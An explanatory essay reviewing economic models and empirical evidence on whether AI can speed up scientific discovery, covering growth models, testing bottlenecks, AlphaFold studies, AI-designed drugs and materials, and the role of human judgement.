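The estimates of past automation are the least reliable part of the work. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when, a step they describe as "heroic". From its answers they calculate that, in American private business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

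Davidson and colleagues also allow for bottlenecks, and find that growth can still explode if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can explode despite weak links. The two teams disagree mainly about how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks.

### Whether firms would still want to innovate

The models so far mostly assume that research happens whenever it is possible. But firms also need a reason to pay for it, and AI could weaken that reason. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, a successful firm earns monopoly profits until a rival's innovation displaces it. Firms choose how far apart the ideas they try to combine are. Distant combinations are harder to achieve but more valuable. AI makes them easier, which encourages radical research, but it also helps rivals, so each monopoly ends sooner. A radical innovation shortens its producer's monopoly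 further, because it gives rivals more to build on.

Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci simulate the balance between these effects. In their main case, firms attempt more distant combinations until AI does about 80 percent of research tasks, and then become more cautious. Growth keeps rising because smaller innovations arrive more often. With other parameter values, firms become more cautious when AI does about 25 percent of tasks, and growth peaks when AI's share reaches about 70 percent, then declines.

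These percentages are illustrations, not estimates from data. The authors assume that the price of AI rises in step with knowledge, which helps keep growth steady in the long run. If AI became cheaper relative to wages, that restraint on growth would weaken.

Trammell and Korinek describe a similar but more general limit. If innovations arrived ever faster, the expected life of each monopoly would shrink towards zero, and firms would stop investing before growth could explode. This is a strong reason to doubt that private companies could lead such an explosion, but it applies much less to universities and publicly funded laboratories, which don't depend on monopoly profits.

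### What happens within ten years

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast seems to contradict all this most clearly. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.55 percent and GDP by at most 0.90 percent over ten years. If growth doubled immediately from 2 to 4 percent, GDP after a decade would be about 21 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

Most of that gap arises because Acemoglu studied AI taking over tasks in the production of goods and services, and deliberately left out changes to science, which he thought unlikely to matter much within ten years. Agrawal and colleagues disagree, and point to AlphaFold, the protein-structure system whose creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But they accept that experiments and clinical trials could limit the overall gain for a long time.

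Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of Acemoglu's empirical assumptions and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, as Jones and Tonetti report. Acemoglu's own figures imply less than 0.1 points. Neither estimate tests the 2019 chapter's claim about how fast researchers find new ideas.

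## What the evidence says about prediction, testing and human judgement

Most evidence on whether AI helps researchers find new ideas faster comes from individual sciences. It bears on three disputes: whether slow testing cancels the gains from better prediction, whether AI draws scientists towards familiar topics, and whether human judgement is still needed.

### Ranking candidates and paying for tests

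In the 2019 chapter, testing a promising combination costs nothing. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl add a testing cost in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023), published in *Research Policy* in 2024. In the new model, researchers search a fixed space of designs, such as all the molecules that chemists could build from a set of parts, instead of combinations of ideas. Current AI tools search this kind of space. They now think combining ideas might suit an AI with something close to human general intelligence.

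A predictive model gives each design a probability of success, and the team tests the most promising designs first. The team stops when a test succeeds, or when the next design's chance of success is too low to justify the cost of a test.

Suppose a success is worth 100, a test costs 5, and three candidate drugs have a 30, 10 and 2 percent chance of working. The team tests the first and, if that fails, the second. It never tests the third, because a 2 percent chance of 100 is worth only 2, less than the cost of the test. The search succeeds 37 percent of the time, takes 1.7 tests on average and earns an expected profit of 28.5. Now suppose a better prediction model revises the chances to 38, 3 and 1 percent. Only the first drug is worth testing. The search succeeds 38 percent of the time, takes one test and earns an expected profit of 33.

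When there are many candidates, the gain from an AI ranking depends on how many tests the team can run. If 10 of 1,000 candidates work and the team can run 100 tests, testing in random order finds one success on average. If an AI ranking puts half the successes in the top 100, the team finds five. The table extends the example to other numbers of tests, assuming that the ranking is no better than random within the top 100 or among the other 900.

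| Tests | Successes found in random order | Successes found with the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 |
| 200 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

Agrawal and colleagues argue that better predictions make testing capacity more valuable, so investment in each should encourage investment in the other. In this example, that is true of the first 100 tests, which find five times as many successes with the ranking as without it. But the next 100 find only 0.6 successes with the ranking, compared with 1 without it, so the ranking gives a team that can already run 100 tests less reason to pay for more. In their model, too, the number of tests worth running can rise or fall as predictions improve.

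The last row matters for growth because a fixed search space contains a fixed number of successes. A better ranking helps researchers find them sooner but doesn't add any.

The length of a test affects how a team should search. A team that tests the top 100 candidates one at a time and stops at the first success needs about 17 tests on average, which would take about 17 days if each test takes a day and 17 years if each takes a year. With year-long tests, the team would do better to run a batch at once. A batch of 30 has an 84 percent chance of including a success, but the team pays for all 30 tests. Agrawal and colleagues therefore expect laboratories to settle into either slow testing in batches or fast testing in sequence. They think science could get stuck with slow testing even where fast testing would be better for society, so they argue for public support of "self-driving labs", in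 which robots run the tests and the results improve the next predictions.

### Whether slow testing cancels the gain

*AI in Science* divides research into four stages, ending with design and testing. A drug team, for example, first chooses a question, such as which malfunctioning protein to target. It then comes up with an idea for treating the disease, designs a particular molecule, and tests it.

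The chemist Richard Robson shared the 2025 Nobel Prize for work that illustrates the difference between ideas and designs. He proposed, by analogy with the structure of diamond, that metal ions and molecules could assemble into regular crystals full of cavities. His idea led to a huge range of possible materials, known as metal-organic frameworks. Finding the best framework for a particular use is a design problem, and Agrawal and colleagues think AI has helped most with such problems so far.

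Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's model multiplies the productivities of the stages together, so better design raises overall productivity even if testing stays slow. Design productivity is the share of tests that succeed, and testing productivity is the number of tests a scientist can run. A scientist who runs 20 tests a year with a 1 percent success rate has one success every five years on average. At 5 percent, the scientist has one a year without testing any faster.

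Bottlenecks appear when the stages take time, because their durations add up to the project's total time. If design takes one year of a ten-year project, making it instant leaves nine years and speeds up the project by only 11 percent. If testing takes eight of the ten years, doubling its speed would shorten the project to six years, making it 67 percent faster.

Both calculations can apply to the same drug. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives rough pass rates from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA): 70 percent in Phase 1 trials, 33 percent in Phase 2 and 25 to 30 percent in Phase 3. Of 100 drugs that enter trials, six or seven pass all three phases. If AI doubled the Phase 2 pass rate, about 13 would pass all three, even if every trial took as long as before. Slow trials therefore don't rule out a large gain. But to achieve it, AI would have to predict which drugs work in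 patients, which is much harder than predicting which molecules bind to a protein.

The bottleneck also varies between industries. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, slides for a talk on joint work with Agrawal and McHale, Oettl (2026) reports that AI has cut the time for laying out a computer chip's circuit from months to hours, but manufacturers must still fabricate the chip and check its reliability. Software developers can run most tests on a computer, so AI can go through all four stages thousands of times without waiting for a physical experiment.

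### Proteins, drugs and materials

AlphaFold2 provides the best evidence on what happens when prediction suddenly becomes cheap. Finding a protein's structure by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, AlphaFold2 gave researchers hundreds of thousands of predicted structures.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the rate at which laboratories solve protein structures by experiment has hardly changed since AlphaFold2's release. Structural biologists now use its predictions as templates for interpreting their own data. To measure the effect on other research, Hill and Stein compared proteins that already had an experimental structure, for which AlphaFold2 added little, with proteins that had none. Basic research on the proteins without a structure rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the others. Early drug research did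 not shift in the same way during the first three years, but that result is imprecise and leaves out tests that drug companies never publish.

This fits the idea of a bottleneck later in the process, since biologists may need to learn what a protein does before anyone can design a drug for it. Another piece of evidence from Agrawal and colleagues is weaker than they suggest. They cite a 2024 study by Cavalli as showing that specialist laboratories responded to AlphaFold by hiring biologists to check its predictions. According to Hill and Stein, Cavalli studied the less accurate 2018 version and found that laboratories run by life scientists hired more computer scientists. That would suggest a shortage of AI skills more than of testing.

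As of October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest was zasocitinib, on which the agency should decide in early 2027. The developer of one earlier candidate dropped it in Phase 1, and another candidate failed in Phase 2. Approval of zasocitinib would be ambiguous evidence about AI, because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. A few results also can't show whether AI has improved pass rates in clinical trials. That would require comparing a large group of AI-designed drugs with a similar group of other drugs.

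In materials science, predictions far outnumber confirmed results. Google DeepMind's GNoME system assessed more than two million possible crystals and identified 380,000 as probably stable. Its developers reported in *Nature* in 2023 that other laboratories had made 736 of these, about 0.2 percent. This supports the accuracy of the predictions, but those laboratories had not relied on GNoME. A stable crystal may also have no practical use.

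Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum chemistry simulations to predict which metal-organic frameworks might capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics questioned whether the predicted frameworks would bind the gas well enough. One of the scientists replied that the team had wanted to try out new methods and had not set out to identify new materials conclusively.

For a few months, one study seemed to offer much more direct evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described an AI tool that a large American company had given to 1,018 materials scientists. The Decoder summarised the reported gains as 44 percent more new materials, 39 percent more patents and 17 percent more product innovations.

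MIT disowned the study in May 2025 after a confidential review. It said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", asked for the paper to be withdrawn from its preprint server, and said the author was no longer at MIT. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper thanks in a footnote, said that nobody should rely on its findings. The 44 percent figure is therefore not evidence, even as a rough estimate, and no comparable study of an industrial laboratory has replaced it.

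### Whether AI widens or narrows the search

A tool that makes each scientist more productive could still slow scientific progress if it led everyone to work on the same problems. In the 2019 chapter's terms, more duplication means a lower λ, so the same number of researchers would make fewer discoveries.

Agrawal and colleagues discuss two large studies. Hao and co-authors (2026) examined 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2024. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.6 percent narrower range of topics and was associated with 22 percent less follow-on engagement between scientists. Kusumegi and co-authors (2026) studied the use of language models between 2018 and 2024. Adopters posted 36 to 60 percent more papers, depending on the preprint server, and AI-assisted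 searching was associated with more diverse sources.

The two studies can both be right, because scientists can read more widely and still end up on the same popular topics. Neither shows that AI caused the difference between its users and other scientists. If only scientists with big laboratories adopted AI, and they already published three times as much as everyone else, AI users would publish three times as much even if AI had no effect. Similarly, AI may be most useful in fields with plenty of data, where research was already concentrated. Papers are also a poor measure of discoveries, especially now that language models make them easier to write.

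AlphaFold2 again allows a better comparison, because its predictions were much more reliable for some proteins than for others. In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) used this variation to study 530,495 proteins. They estimate that full coverage by usable predictions raised the number of experimental structures deposited for a protein by 41 percent. Follow-up work on proteins that already had a structure rose by 64 percent, while the number of first structures for other proteins did not increase. The new structures included more shapes of known proteins and fewer entirely new folds.

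The 41 percent effect that Mohnen and Gans found is compatible with Hill and Stein's nearly flat total. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with better and worse predictions, so part of the effect could come from laboratories switching from one group of proteins to the other.

The Innovation Growth Lab reached a more favourable conclusion about novelty. Google DeepMind (2025) reports the lab's finding that researchers who used AlphaFold2 submitted over 40 percent more novel experimental structures, and that these were more likely to differ from known ones. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold2 and supported the work, although the lab says it kept full control of the methods and report. A greater concern is that ambitious researchers may have adopted the tool sooner. Mohnen and Gans avoid this problem by comparing proteins instead of researchers, so their finding deserves more weight. The Innovation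 Growth Lab found only moderate and mixed effects on patents, clinical articles and research on disease.

AlphaFold2 therefore seems to have led biologists who use protein structures towards less-studied proteins, and the specialists who determine structures towards familiar ones. The second effect could hold back future AI, because new experiments provide its training data. In the 2023 model, a team can choose to test an unlikely candidate because the result would improve later predictions. But the team pays for the test while other teams share the benefit, so without public funding laboratories will tend to run too few such experiments.

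### Whether people must supply the judgement

Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgement will remain essential to science for roughly the next ten years. They use "judgement" to mean recognising what matters, weighing conflicting aims and guessing at causes. They emphasise abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for guessing at an explanation for a surprising fact. In March 2026 they named mathematics and theoretical physics as fields where AI "struggles with abductive inference and paradigm-shifting insights".

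Agrawal and colleagues' own account gives reasons to doubt this for mathematics. They report that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof can solve competition-level problems, and that software can check whether a proof is correct. They also cite a rule, which they credit to DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, that AI should do well where the space of possibilities is vast, the goal is clear, and data are plentiful or easy to simulate. Proving a stated theorem meets the first two conditions, and a proof checker can supply feedback on any number of attempts, so the rule gave them reason to expect rapid progress in mathematics. Drug discovery has no equivalent checker, because no computer can confirm that a drug works.

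Their example of abduction, the ARC puzzles, shows how quickly such limits can change. The solver has to work out a hidden rule from a few coloured grids. In early 2024 leading models struggled to score above 9 percent on the original puzzles, but by the end of that year OpenAI's o3 had reached 87.5 percent. Scores fell back to low single digits on a harder second version in 2025, but by January 2026 the best AI score on it was 54.2 percent, against 60 percent for an individual person. Agrawal and colleagues expected the gap to narrow but persist across the wide range of tasks that call for judgement, and this record makes their ten-year assumption look risky.

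Puzzles and stated theorems test the ability to find ideas more than the ability to choose questions, because someone else has set the problem. AI can help with questions too. In an example from *AI in Science*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) started from the fact that a defendant's appearance predicts whether a judge will order detention before trial. Their algorithm altered mug shots to raise the predicted chance of release, and people then described the differences they saw. The main ones were how well-groomed the defendants looked and how full their faces were. A person looking through the photographs unaided would probably have missed the second. People still had to put the algorithm's pattern into words, and the researchers had chosen to study judges' decisions.

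Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) used an algorithm to look for cases that an existing theory fails to explain. They tried it on expected utility theory, a standard account of how people choose between risky options. Peirce thought scientific inquiry begins with such surprises. But a person has to give the algorithm a theory, and Agrawal and colleagues expect that people may also have to pick the few anomalies worth pursuing from a long list. Neither example shows how well AI would choose between drug trials that take years, or decide which diseases deserve funding.

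If people keep an important role, the gains will depend on how many scientists can use AI well. Agrawal and colleagues model a workforce in which only some scientists have that expertise. As a simplified example, suppose AI raises the output of scientists who can use it by 50 percent. Total output then rises by 5 percent if they make up 10 percent of the workforce, and by 30 percent if they make up 60 percent. Training more scientists to use AI also reduces the extra pay that scarce experts could demand.

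The evidence for this model is still limited. Oettl shows that after the language model BERT was released in 2018, the share of AI experts grew faster in social science and humanities subfields that already had more of them. This finding covers who adopted AI but not whether they discovered more. The model also rules out automation by assumption. If AI can design experiments and interpret the results itself, the expertise needed to use it may become less of a constraint.

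### What productivity figures can show

Official US productivity statistics can't yet settle these disputes, mainly because discoveries take a long time to affect the economy. A drug that AI designed in 2026 might not reach patients until the late 2030s, because Oettl says clinical trials alone take more than ten years. Factories took 30 to 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine.

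Scientists had also barely begun to use the latest models in the period covered by the research on adoption. Agrawal and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.9 percent of scientific papers in 2024 used foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. The typical model in those papers was 26 times smaller than the typical new release. Weak productivity growth so far would therefore be poor evidence of what AI can do for research.

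Strong growth would be hard to interpret too. Companies also use AI for customer service, programming and office work, which can raise productivity without any new discoveries. The early effect of better research could be tiny by comparison. If AI made research 50 percent more productive in fields that account for a tenth of technological progress, total factor productivity growth of 0.4 percent a year, the rate between 2004 and 2014, would rise to 0.42 percent. Robert Gordon's averages for this growth rate fell by 0.63 percentage points between the decade before 2004 and the decade after it, so a change of 0.02 points would be too small to notice.
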